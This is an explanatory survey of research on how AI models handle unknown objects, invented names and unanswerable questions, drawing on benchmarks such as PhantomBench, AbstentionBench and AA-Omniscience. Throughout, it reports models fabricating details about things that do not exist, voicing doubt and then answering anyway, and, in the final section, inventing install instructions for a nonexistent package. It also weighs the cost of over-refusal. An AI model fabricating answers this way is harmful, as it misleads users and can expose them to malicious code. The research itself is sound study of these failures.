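A correct answer scores 1 for an exact day, 0.54 for a year, 0.36 for a decade and 0.18 for a century, and a wrong date scores −1. Suppose a model is certain of the year and has a probability p of being right about the day. Giving the full date has an expected score of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is higher than the 0.54 for giving just the year only if p is above about 0.77.

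The most useful comparison is with a program that cuts every answer to the same level, such as the year. This makes answers more general without any awareness of which ones are doubtful, much like the fixed penalty on specific words in the 2019 naming experiment. Ellinger and Groh chose the level for each model afterwards to give the best possible score. These were the average scores for dates, multiplied by 100:

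| Model | Original | Same level for every answer | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | −73.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −23.8 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 20.0 | 29.3 | 37.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −2.6 | 29.9 | 15.5 |

Training worked clearly better than the fixed level in Ministral and Qwen. The two were about equal in the smallest model, and the fixed level was much better in Gemma. Training could also change the models' answers and how often they declined, so falling back on more general answers may not account for all of the gain.

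More direct evidence comes from questions on other subjects. Ellinger and Groh used the original model's token probabilities to identify the questions on which it was least and most confident, then compared the two groups. In all four models, training was more likely to make an answer more general when the original model's confidence had been low. The odds were about 11 times higher for Qwen on one question set, but only 1.3 times higher for the smallest model on another. So a model can learn to give more general answers in a way that depends at least partly on its own confidence.

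A model can be confident and wrong, because it can repeat the same false date 20 times. The training also made Gemma less likely to say it didn't know. On new kinds of questions, the original Gemma gave the better answer in 1,103 comparisons. In 916 of these, the original abstained and the trained version answered wrongly. Ellinger and Groh suspect that requiring only 16 of 20 samples to agree may have led the model to answer too often.

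### Knowing the object but not producing its name

The distinction that naming studies make between an unknown object and a missing name also applies to language models. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, gave three small models descriptions of 200 everyday objects and asked for the names. A separate test gave each model the name and had it choose the right description from four. Some items had unclear results, and the rest fell into three groups:

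| Model | Produced the name | Chose the description but didn't produce the name | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 30 | 65 | 27 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 148 | 33 | 5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 138 | 39 | 6 |

In most of the clear failures, the model could still connect the name with the right description. The smallest model named so few objects that it may simply have struggled with the task's format.

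Cárdenas Piepereit also looked for traces of the name inside the models by comparing each model's internal state after it read a description with its states for the correct name and ten similar control names. The score was 1 if the correct name was the closest match, ½ if it was second, and so on. Chance would give an average of 0.27, and the best layers in the three models reached 0.76, 0.90 and 0.91.

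Copying the description's states into a prompt that only repeated the word "thing" also made the correct name more probable. This is almost the same as giving the model the description, so a better test is to compare the effect with that of copying states from a description of a closely related object. When the states were copied halfway through the networks, those from the correct description typically made the name 2 to 47 times as probable as those from the related description did, depending on the model and the style of description. Copying only the last word's state at that depth had almost no effect.

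Copying the states raised the name's probability less for objects that a model had failed to name than for similar objects that it had named. The similarity scores of the two groups didn't differ significantly. Cárdenas Piepereit takes these results to mean that information about the name was reduced but not absent. Another test checked whether a model's states for two wordings of a description were as consistent for unnamed objects as for named ones. They were in Phi-3-mini, but the results for the other two models were inconclusive or fragile. The study compares these failures to the tip-of-the-tongue experience only as an analogy, and doesn't test whether a model registers that it has a name it can't produce.

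A model can also be worse at using what it sees when it has no name for it. *VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked models to match a marked shape in one picture to one of four shapes in a second. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 99.7% of the time with common shapes like stars and circles, but only 57.1% with random squiggles. When it reasoned step by step about the squiggles, its accuracy fell to 37.7%, apparently because it made up misleading descriptions. Yet comparing its internal states for the shapes gave the right match 86.1% of the time.

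Teaching models arbitrary names for the squiggles closed much of the gap, and training them directly on the matching task worked better. Describing an input instead of naming it is therefore not always safe, because the model may invent the description too.

### How far a new name spreads

A coined name is useful only if both speakers apply it to the same things. Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025), in *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, had pairs of people repeatedly describe a set of images to each other until they settled on shared expressions. The agreement carried over to images they hadn't discussed. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (Bingham, 2026) cites recent experiments in which leading vision-language models (which take images as well as text) didn't shorten their descriptions over time or reuse ones that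 had worked.

Holland, Mather and colleagues (2016), in *Get Your Facts Right*, told some three- and four-year-olds that a new object was "called a Modi" and others that it came "from a place called Modi". The children systematically extended both the name and this kind of fact to other objects of the same type.

*Would you still call this Dax?* tested how far models extend an invented name. Its 90 concepts are 30 familiar objects, 30 combinations, such as a cross between a boar and a toaster, and 30 entirely new objects. Image generators and editing programs altered each picture in 11 ways, such as changing its colour or removing parts, with up to 20 steps of increasing strength, which produced 19,176 images.

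In one test, five models were given a picture of an object with its new name, along with some other captioned pictures, and then had to caption an altered version of the object. They used the new names least for familiar objects and most for entirely new ones. A model told that a chair was a "blomwich" often still called it a chair. Children similarly tend to resist a second name for something they can already name.

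In another test, the models saw the original and an altered version and rated from 1 to 7 whether both could have the same name. Thirty people gave 2,400 ratings of 800 of these pairs. Models and people mostly agreed that missing parts and changed shapes mattered more than colour. But by the tenth step of removing parts or changing the shape, the average human rating was below 3, while most models still gave between 4 and 6. As the changes grew, people also became much stricter about new objects than familiar ones, while the models hardly did.

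Some of this may come from a tendency to agree. When the researchers showed Qwen2-VL two completely unrelated objects, it most often gave a 3, but in 30% of cases it gave a 6, agreeing that both could have the same name. The researchers also checked 100 of the altered pictures and found that 18 were flawed or unsuitable.

The study measures how widely models apply a name they have been taught. The models had a name available from the start, and the rating scale had no option for "I don't know what this is". A model that applies "dax" too broadly might still respond that it doesn't know what something is if it hadn't been given the word.

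### Unknown objects and current vision-language models

Recent tests on unusual images mostly measure whether a model recognises something, not what it says when it doesn't. *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 vision-language models on 560 unusual concepts, including recent inventions, fictional things and objects from less familiar cultures. A model counted as recognising a concept if its match score between the picture and the phrase exceeded a threshold set on ordinary pictures. Every model recognised less than 80% of the full set and less than 60% of a harder subset, and newer models weren't reliably better. The models didn't have to name anything, so the test doesn't show whether they would give a wrong name or fall back on a more general word or a description.

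*Seeing without Looking* (2026) comes closer by giving seven open models an explicit "unknown" option. These are the shares of questions on which some of them chose it:

| Model | Normal picture | No picture | Heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12B | 3% | 0% | 78% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1% | 0% | 81% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| InternVL3 8B | 0% | 11% | 1% |
| Molmo 7B | 1% | 0% | 16% |

Gemma and the largest Qwen model often chose "unknown" for a noisy picture but never when there was no picture. They may have learned to associate the option with pictures that look damaged. The smaller Qwen model did not choose "unknown" in any of these conditions.

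Adding noise to a picture tests how models handle poor visibility rather than unfamiliarity. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes models as tending to answer confidently and wrongly about unfamiliar subjects, such as rare species, and trains them to say "I don't know" instead. *Reflexive Guidance* (Kim, Lee and Hwang, 2024) had similarly found that models given a list of categories plus "none of these classes" tended to avoid answers outside the listed categories. In *Certainly Uncertain* (Chandu, Li and colleagues, 2024), models rarely admitted ignorance even when the picture didn't contain the answer.

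A single "unknown" option also combines replies that naming studies record separately. A model could choose it because it doesn't recognise the object, recognises it but can't find the name, or has been given a poor picture. Researchers could test whether models answer differently in these cases by giving them the codes that the Kannada speakers used, along with clear pictures of both familiar and new objects.

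## Questions about things that do not exist

To mark a model's answer about the date of a real but obscure battle, a tester needs to know the correct date. A wrong date could also be a slip about a battle the model does know something about. An invented battle avoids both problems because it has no date, so any date the model gives is made up. A good answer would say that the battle doesn't seem to exist, or at least that the model doesn't recognise it.

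Jung and Gonen applied this idea on a large scale in PhantomBench, released in June 2026. It contains 36,901 invented terms and 25,510 invented entities, and they tested 21 models on all or part of it.

### How PhantomBench invents names

Terms are general expressions from medicine, science and law, such as "nuclear chemistry". To invent a term, a program first blends pairs of real words, cutting each at a common prefix or suffix, so that "enteric" and "macromolecule" become "entermolecule". It then replaces half the words in a real term with words from a pool of real and blended ones, which turns "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry".

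Entities are particular events, places and creative works. The program collects word patterns that are common in a category, such as "Battle for" among historical events, and combines them with rarer words from the same category, such as "Wagner". The invented names include the "Battle for Wagner" and a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human".

The program then searched for each name in the Dolma corpus, using four styles of capitalisation, and discarded every name it found. Two fluent English speakers rated a sample of the remaining names alongside rare real ones. Their ratings of invented and real terms didn't differ significantly, but they rated the invented entities as less specific than the real ones (2.64 out of 5, compared with 3.62).

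One type of question asks whether the thing exists, as in "Is 'X' a real event?" The other types assume it exists and ask what it means, when it happened or emerged, and where. Some terms also have questions about the word's origin, its uses and related concepts.

Another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether each reply rᵢ abstains. The hallucination rate is the share of the N replies that don't:

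HR = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[rᵢ does not abstain]

Four people labelled 120 replies, and the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. The definition of abstention is broad. A reply counts if it expresses doubt, suggests that the name is a typo, asks for context or openly guesses a meaning from the parts of the name. It also counts if it withholds the requested detail but still treats the thing as real, as "This festival has no fixed location" would. The rate therefore misses some replies that accept an invented thing.

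### Denying that a thing exists, then describing it

The same model can give contradictory answers about the same kind of invented name. These are hallucination rates, in percent, for questions about whether something exists and where it is or happened:

| Model | Terms: exists? | Terms: where? | Entities: exists? | Entities: where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning effort | 4.1 | 72.7 | 4.7 | 80.4 |
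| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9.4 | 59.0 | 15.2 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 85.3 | 47.5 | 85.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8 | 15.8 | 29.3 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.9 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 18.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 3.6 | 7.4 | 3.7 |

GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, said that only about 4% of the invented terms existed when asked directly, but described 73% of them when asked about a place. When asked where the invented "Delta Air train crash" happened, Gemma 3 12B answered North Tarrytown, New York, and gave the disaster a second name.

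Some of the place questions about terms can easily be answered without naming a location. For example, "Where is the term 'entermolecule chemistry' commonly used?" can be answered with "in chemistry". But the questions about events ask where the event happened, and GPT-OSS shows an even larger contrast on those.

Jung and Gonen suggest that models are more likely to fabricate an answer when the question presupposes that the thing exists. This makes sense because people rarely ask where a battle took place unless there was one, so the question itself is evidence that the battle happened. A person asked about the Battle for Wagner might also assume that it happened, but most people wouldn't then name a town as its location.

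The effect doesn't appear in every model. Llama 3.1 8B made more errors when asked whether something existed than when asked where it was. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted invented entities almost as often as it gave them locations. Across the six models that answered the full benchmark, the average error rate was 16.2% for existence, 22.0% for dates, 28.7% for places and 33.4% for meanings. Jung and Gonen note that questions about meaning allow a wider range of plausible answers than questions about dates. This may partly explain the differences, but it doesn't fit GPT-OSS, which invented places for terms more often than meanings.

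The contrast seems to show that a model has the information it needs to reject an invented name but doesn't use it when the question assumes the name is real. However, "Is this a real term?" also invites doubt, and a program that always answered "no" would have a hallucination rate of zero on questions about invented names. Asking the same questions about real things controls for this. Jung and Gonen did so for eight models, and most abstained much more on invented names than on common ones. GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-R1 weren't among the eight, so the most striking contrasts lack this control.

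### Size, specialist training and reasoning

Larger models were better at abstaining only up to a point. These are the hallucination rates, in percent, averaged over the four main question types:

| Model | Terms | Entities |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.2 | 19.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.3 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 4.1 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 9.6 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.3 | 5.1 |
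| Llama 3 70B | 22.3 | 21.0 |

When asked whether invented terms existed, the largest Qwen model did almost as well as the 14B model, with error rates of 3.8% and 3.2%. But when asked for a place, it gave one for 14.1% of the terms, compared with 3.3% for the smaller model. Its higher average error rate on terms therefore comes mostly from questions that presuppose the thing is real. The models may have had different post-training, so size isn't necessarily the cause.

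Specialist training had mixed effects. MedGemma 4B, a medical version of Gemma, hallucinated on about 47% of invented medical terms, against 90% for the general model. BioMistral did worse than its base model, the general Mistral, at 76% against 67%. The legal model SaulLM did much worse than general Mistral on legal terms, at 90% against 64%. Specialist training exposes a model to more real terms in its field, which could help it recognise a false one, but it also trains the model more in explaining such terms.

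Jung and Gonen report that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, hallucinated more than the other models. Their comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models differ in many other ways. Gemma 3 12B, which isn't one of their reasoning models, did worse than the reasoning models GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-R1 on every type of question.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) makes a better comparison, testing reasoning models against the ordinary models that developers built them from. The benchmark has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some have a false premise or no known answer. Others leave out essential information, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much medicine to give a dog. The main measure is recall, which here means the share of these questions on which a model abstains.

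Reasoning training reduced abstention by an average of 24% in comparisons of Llama 3.3 70B with its DeepSeek-R1 version and Qwen 2.5 32B with s1.1. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training concentrates on. The researchers made problems in these subjects unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question, which might leave only "How many are left?" The reasoning models often made up the missing information.

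The models sometimes expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. They seem to have detected a problem and not acted on it. The doubt could also be partly a habit, since s1's developers trained it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work. When the judge read the reasoning as well as the answer, it counted more abstentions, but more of these were on answerable questions.

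The two studies seem to disagree about longer reasoning, but the improvement reported in PhantomBench is based on too few finished replies to mean much. Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's reasoning limit in steps from 512 tokens to 4,096. Its accuracy rose, while its abstention stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. In PhantomBench, GPT-OSS's measured hallucination rate on invented place names fell from 73% to 44% when its reasoning effort was raised from low to medium. But at medium effort the model finished only a quarter of these replies before reaching the length limit, and the 44% covers only those. The rate for all replies could be anywhere from 11% to 86%, depending on what the unfinished ones would have been.

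Kirichenko and colleagues also found that size had almost no effect on abstention across Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. A prompt describing when to abstain increased abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models, without many more unnecessary refusals. At least some of the failures therefore came from the models' default behaviour. But the judge, a small Llama model, matched human labels on only 88% of a sample, and all the tested models date from 2025 or earlier.

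### Declining the right questions

A model can achieve a low hallucination rate by declining every question. In *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, Madhusudhan, Madhusudhan and colleagues (2025) therefore tabulate results separately for answerable and unanswerable questions. A selective model abstains on the unanswerable ones and answers the rest.

Suppose one model declines 95% of questions about invented things and 40% of those about real things, while another declines 80% and 2%. If 100 out of 10,000 questions concern invented things, the first model declines 15 more of them than the second, but it also declines 3,960 questions about real things, compared with 198 for the second. Most users would be better off with the second model, despite the first model's lower hallucination rate.

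Jung and Gonen found a milder version of this problem. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B had some of the lowest hallucination rates, but they also abstained more than other models on common real concepts. Some of these abstentions were probably reasonable. In a larger share of the abstentions on common concepts, the model treated the concept as real but declined to give the requested detail. For example, the question of where someone discovered "nuclear chemistry" has no obvious answer.

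Abstention on invented names correlated much more strongly with abstention on rare names than with abstention on common ones. Part of this gap may be statistical, because abstention on common names was mostly low and so had less room to vary. Most models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare names, which supports the idea that models treat the two alike.

If so, the models are responding to unfamiliarity, and a flat denial is risky. "There is no such festival" would be true of an invented festival but false of a tiny real one, while "I don't know of that festival" would be true in both cases. A test with only invented names gives both replies equal credit.

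A reply classed as an abstention can also contain fabrications, which a single label for the whole reply does not record. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that the judge had classed as abstentions and found that 23 made specific claims about related things. They checked these claims against web sources and found false or invented information in 11 replies, or 17% of the 64. One reply from Mistral 7B said that the Delta Air train crash was not widely known, then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport.

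### Current models on hard factual questions

The newest commercial models in PhantomBench are from the Gemini 2.5 family, released in 2025. For the models of late 2026, the most useful evidence comes from difficult questions about real things, with scoring that penalises a wrong answer more than declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, argues that scoring models only on accuracy has probably contributed to their unreliability, because a wrong guess then scores no worse than declining to answer.

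If C is the percentage of correct answers and W the percentage of wrong ones, the benchmark's two other measures are

net score = C − W

hallucination rate = W / (100 − C)

The second, the hallucination rate, is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model answered wrongly, answered partially or declined. A model that gets 60% of questions right, gets 10% wrong and declines 30% has a net score of 50 and a hallucination rate of 25%.

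The leaderboards usually list accuracy and net score, and the other figures can be worked out from these. The table combines results for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which launched in October 2026. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. All figures are approximate percentages.

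| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 56 | 40 | 4 | 91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 55 | 22 | 23 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65 | 22 | 13 | 63 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11 |

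Gemini 3 Pro did well because of its factual knowledge. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that it answered 72.1% of questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual answers, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On AA-Omniscience, it answered almost every question, including those it could not answer correctly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* also attributed the model's lead mainly to accuracy, and noted that only four of the 40 models then tested had a net score above zero.

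The improvement from Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro came almost entirely from abstention. The net score rose from 16 to 33, while accuracy fell by a point. If the newer model had declined an extra 19% of questions at random, it would have lost about 11 points of accuracy. The extra abstentions therefore seem to have been mostly on questions it would have got wrong, unless a large gain in knowledge made up for the lost accuracy.

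When the benchmark launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's strong position to a low hallucination rate. By the time of Fable 5, Anthropic led on accuracy instead, and *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reported that the model ranked only 15th on avoiding hallucinations. Fable 5.1's rates of right and wrong answers then each rose by about two points, so its net score stayed at 43.

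Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the same pattern in Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. On factual questions without access to sources, it abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had also improved mainly in knowledge. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of that model's system card, it answered 60.1% of a set of hard questions correctly, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 4.6. It was unsure about only 12.9%, so it got about 27% wrong.

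Most of the difference in net score between Gemini 3 Pro and Fable 5.1 on the first version also comes from knowledge. Gemini's score would have risen from 16 to about 37 with Fable 5.1's level of knowledge and its own hallucination rate of 91%. Fable's lower hallucination rate accounts for the remaining six points.

On version 1.1, Gemini 4 Carbon led with a net score of 54, against 46 for Fable 5.1. When it answered, it was right about 93% of the time, compared with about 76% for Fable 5.1. A user who can check the answers might still prefer Fable 5.1 because it got more questions right.

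Gemini 4 Argon had an even lower hallucination rate, 4%, but that figure means little without its accuracy. On the first version, the lowest rate in autumn 2026 was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that probably declined nearly everything it didn't know because it knew so little. These results don't show how the newest models respond to a question about the Battle for Wagner, because every question on AA-Omniscience has an answer and the models never had to reject a false premise.

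### Names that might exist, and answers from the web

Nobody can prove that an invented name refers to nothing. Jung and Gonen may have kept names that existed only in documents outside Dolma, or names coined after its text ends in 2023. An exact search can also miss a real thing under a slightly different name. With tens of thousands of names, a few such mistakes would hardly change the averages, but they could matter to a tester examining individual answers.

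A more serious problem is that some invented phrases have an obvious meaning. PhantomBench's medical terms include "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is skin inflammation, so a model that explains the term as skin inflammation caused by levamisole has interpreted it correctly, even if no doctor has ever used it. The judge's instructions count such a reply as a hallucination unless it is clearly presented as a guess. This may partly explain why questions about meaning had the highest hallucination rates, and it makes dates and places better evidence of fabrication.

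Another difficulty is that the names, once published, may end up in later training data, along with the information that they are fake. Jung and Gonen's program can generate new names, but these would need checking against a newer corpus.

Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots with web search often abstained on invented names, probably because the search found nothing. A test with search therefore measures how a model handles an empty result more than whether it recognises an unfamiliar name. Search also helps less with rare real things, where a few poor matches may prompt a confident answer, and with languages that have less material online. Hospitals and security agencies may not allow a model to search the web, since the query could reveal confidential information.

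## Hedging learned as a way of speaking

A model's expressions of doubt may not depend on its internal state, although tests that give credit for them assume that they do. In Classical Chinese texts, officials often begin a reply with "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed, confident answer. A model trained on such texts could learn the phrase as a courtesy. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a model only on Classical Chinese and found that it used such phrases more often on familiar questions than on unfamiliar ones.

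### A model trained only on Classical Chinese

Classical Chinese was the literary language of China from antiquity to the early 20th century. The researchers trained the model on 1.56 billion tokens of histories, Confucian classics, Buddhist and Daoist texts, medical books and poems, after removing every Latin letter and Arabic numeral. It has 318 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It is a base model, so any doubt it expresses comes from the way those texts are written.

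When asked what the internet is, the model wrote something like an imperial order about manufacturing and naval exercises. It described Bitcoin as the jade that feudal lords presented to their ruler, probably because the last character of the Chinese word for Bitcoin is also an old word for ceremonial gifts. *TimeCapsule* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026) reports similar answers from a model trained only on texts from 1800 to 1875. That model described a computer as a "hypertrophied lung".

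### Real, fabricated and half-fabricated history

Chen and colleagues tested whether the model responded differently to real and invented events by writing three groups of 92 prompts and measuring the perplexity of each prompt.

| Group | Example | Mean perplexity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | The general Huo Qubing marches out from Longxi | 31.3 | 26.3 |
| Fabricated | Emperor Taizong orders the general Li Jing to conquer the Arab empire | 74.7 | 52.5 |
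| Half-fabricated | The poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination and presents the art of flying | 132.8 | 94.4 |

Su Shi did pass the examination in 1057, and only the flying is invented. The differences between the groups are much too large to be due to chance, but the groups overlap. If the perplexities were normally distributed, they would separate fabricated prompts from real ones with an AUROC of about 0.77, and half-fabricated prompts from real ones with an AUROC of about 0.85.

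Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has encoded historical facts and not just grammar. They searched the corpus and found that complete real prompts appeared at most once, so the model wasn't just reproducing them. But the phrase about Huo Qubing marching out from Longxi appeared 40 times, and "conquer the Arabs" never did. A model that only tracked which phrases occur together would also predict the real prompts better. Similarly, "the art of flying" is unexpected after an examination result, whether or not the model has anything like a record of Su Shi's life.

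Some individual examples also fit this simpler explanation. A prompt in which a phoenix lands on an emperor's altar had a perplexity of 19.9, and one in which a heavenly being teaches an emperor magic had 24.7. Both were lower than the 27.1 for a prompt about Li Jing's real campaign against the Turks. Dynastic histories are full of omens and marvels, so these inventions are typical of the genre. Higher perplexity therefore doesn't show that the model has detected that an event is false.

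*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) compares a 7-billion-parameter model trained on English texts up to 1913 with a modern Llama model, which also trained on text about later events. Under the 1913 model, descriptions of events before 1913 took an average of 1.24 bits per byte to encode, and descriptions of later events took 1.60. The Llama model's figure stayed roughly flat over the same centuries, so the later descriptions weren't simply harder to predict. The study didn't measure whether the 1913 model hedged more about later events.

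Even if the signal in the Chinese model reflects history, it would be hard to use. A broader set of ordinary Classical Chinese prompts had a mean perplexity of 229, about three times that of the fabricated events. Any fixed threshold low enough to catch the fabrications would also flag many ordinary prompts. A question about outer space had a perplexity of only 29.5, perhaps because the Chinese term literally means "great emptiness", which suits Daoist writing. The difference between real and fabricated history appears when researchers compare groups of similar prompts, but a model answering a single question has no such group for comparison.

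### "This foolish minister does not know"

To measure expressed doubt, Chen and colleagues generated 30 to 50 continuations of each prompt and searched them for set phrases. These included plain statements ("do not know", "have not heard"), humble formulas ("this foolish minister"), rhetorical questions ("how could one know?") and qualifications ("not necessarily"). They repeated the test at seven checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). On average, the phrases appeared in 8.3% of continuations for familiar questions and 3.5% for unfamiliar ones.

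Chen and colleagues call this a "humility paradox". They argue that a familiar question prompts these formulas because it resembles the exchanges in which officials used them, while a question about a modern invention resembles nothing in the corpus. This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it directly. Researchers could do so by asking about the same unfamiliar subject twice, once plainly and once as an emperor questioning a minister. If the explanation is right, the second version should produce more humble phrases.

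The difference itself is also uncertain. The seven checkpoints come from one training run, and each developed from the one before, so they aren't independent measurements. The test behind the reported p-value of 0.023 assumes they are, and Chen and colleagues call the result only suggestive.

They also report that the model's internal knowledge grew during training while its expressions of doubt did not. Their evidence for the growth is a rise from 1.21 to 1.50 in the ratio of perplexity on fabricated prompts to perplexity on real ones. But they tracked this ratio on only three prompts per group, too few for even the final difference to be statistically significant.

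Searching for phrases is a crude way to measure doubt, because "did not know" in a story can describe a character. GPT-2 XL, an older English model in the same study, was given a prompt saying that the Wright brothers had flown faster than light. The model added that how they did it "is not fully understood today", which expresses ignorance about the method but implies that the flight took place. Word counts cause similar trouble with human speech. *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (Chen, 2026) describes a count that scored "never absolutely totally confident" as highly certain. In one investor's interviews, the correlation between negative and emphatic language was 0.85 by word count but 0.21 when a language model classified whole sentences.

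### English and Japanese models

Chen and colleagues ran similar tests on four English GPT-2 models, trained on web pages, and three Japanese models from the company rinna, trained on Wikipedia and web text. All seven are base models. The last two columns show how often the models' answers contained a phrase expressing doubt.

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity, fabricated ÷ real | Familiar questions | Unfamiliar questions |
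|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 318M | 2.39 | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-2 Small | 124M | 1.70 | 5.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355M | 2.09 | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-2 Large | 774M | 2.47 | 5.7% | 4.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.56B | 2.51 | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| rinna Small | 110M | 0.55 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| rinna Medium | 336M | 0.78 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| rinna 1B | 1.3B | 1.57 | 0.7% | 0.0% |

No model expressed doubt significantly more often on unfamiliar questions. But the Japanese test had only five questions of each kind, with 30 answers per question, so a single answer makes up 0.7% of the answers for each kind. The English test had 10 familiar and 20 unfamiliar questions. GPT-2 XL expressed doubt more often on the unfamiliar ones, but the test was too small to tell whether this was chance.

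For the two smallest Japanese models, the fabricated events were more predictable than the real ones, although the difference wasn't significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that these models are too small to have encoded the history. If so, the real prompts may have had harder wording, and wording could affect the ratios for the other models too.

Chen and colleagues say that the conventions of the training data entirely determine how often a model expresses doubt. The Japanese results fit this, since encyclopaedias rarely hedge. But the comparison changes the language, the questions and the list of phrases along with the training data, so it can't isolate the effect of conventions. A cleaner experiment would train one model on a Chinese corpus and another on the same corpus with the humble formulas removed.

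Hedging also varies with style in newer models. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that responses to neutrally framed prompts were about as formal as responses to prompts framed as news or schoolwork, but contained distinctly more words like "perhaps" and "might".

### Whether preference training is necessary

Chen and colleagues argue from these results that the ability to say "I don't know" doesn't emerge from predicting text and needs an explicit training signal, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, a post-training method that rewards responses people prefer. The experiment can't show that this method is necessary, because none of the eight models had any post-training. It also can't rule out that a larger base model would express doubt more appropriately, since the largest tested had only 1.56 billion parameters.

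Supervised training on example answers can also teach a model to express how confident it is. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) trained GPT-3 this way to state its confidence, with lower values for the kinds of arithmetic it usually got wrong.

Supervised training can just as easily teach a model to repeat a stock phrase. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced where small language models get their statements about whether they are conscious. The standard denial of consciousness was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the example dialogues that developers used for supervised training. When Šekrst removed the formatting that marks a conversation with an assistant, the trained models mostly behaved like base models again. A model could learn to say "I'm not sure" in the same way, although the study examined statements about consciousness,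 not knowledge. Whether the phrase reflects what the model knows probably depends on whether the training examples use it where that particular model is likely to be wrong.

### Expressing doubt and then inventing the answer

Newer models sometimes point out a problem and then carry on as if they hadn't. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open-weight models 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil. Some asked for an impossible algorithm, such as an exact count of distinct items using a fixed amount of memory. Others named a software package that didn't exist. The models wrote code with no real basis in 54% of cases and refused in 31%. They wrongly refused only one of 1,547 similar but feasible requests.

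In a typical failure, a user asked how to use "dotenv-vault-lite", an invented JavaScript package. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. An attacker could register that name and publish malicious code under it, and anyone who followed the instructions would install that code.

About two-thirds of the fabricated answers had no warning. Another 19% included a warning that the package might not exist or that the task might be impossible, followed by the code anyway. Dasu and colleagues call this hedged compliance. It accounted for 4% of fabrications by the two oldest models and 29% by the three models that fabricated least. The researchers suggest that models learn to notice a problem before they learn to act on it.

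The increase from 4% to 29% is partly due to a fall in the number of fabrications. Converting the figures to shares of all the impossible requests gives a clearer picture:

| | Two oldest models | Three models that fabricated least |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated an answer | 87% | 26% |
| Fabricated after a warning | 3–4% | 8% |
| Refused | 4% | 58% |

Warnings followed by fabrication roughly doubled, while refusals rose about fourteenfold. Among responses that were either refusals or hedged compliance, the oldest models went ahead after noting a problem almost half the time, compared with about 12% for the better models. This fits the idea that models get better at acting on a problem they have noticed, but it compares different models rather than one model at different stages of training. The evidence on hedging is also fairly weak. Across all 17 models, the link between fewer fabrications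 and more hedging wasn't quite significant (p = 0.06), and the language model's classifications of fabrication type matched a human's only 67% of the time.

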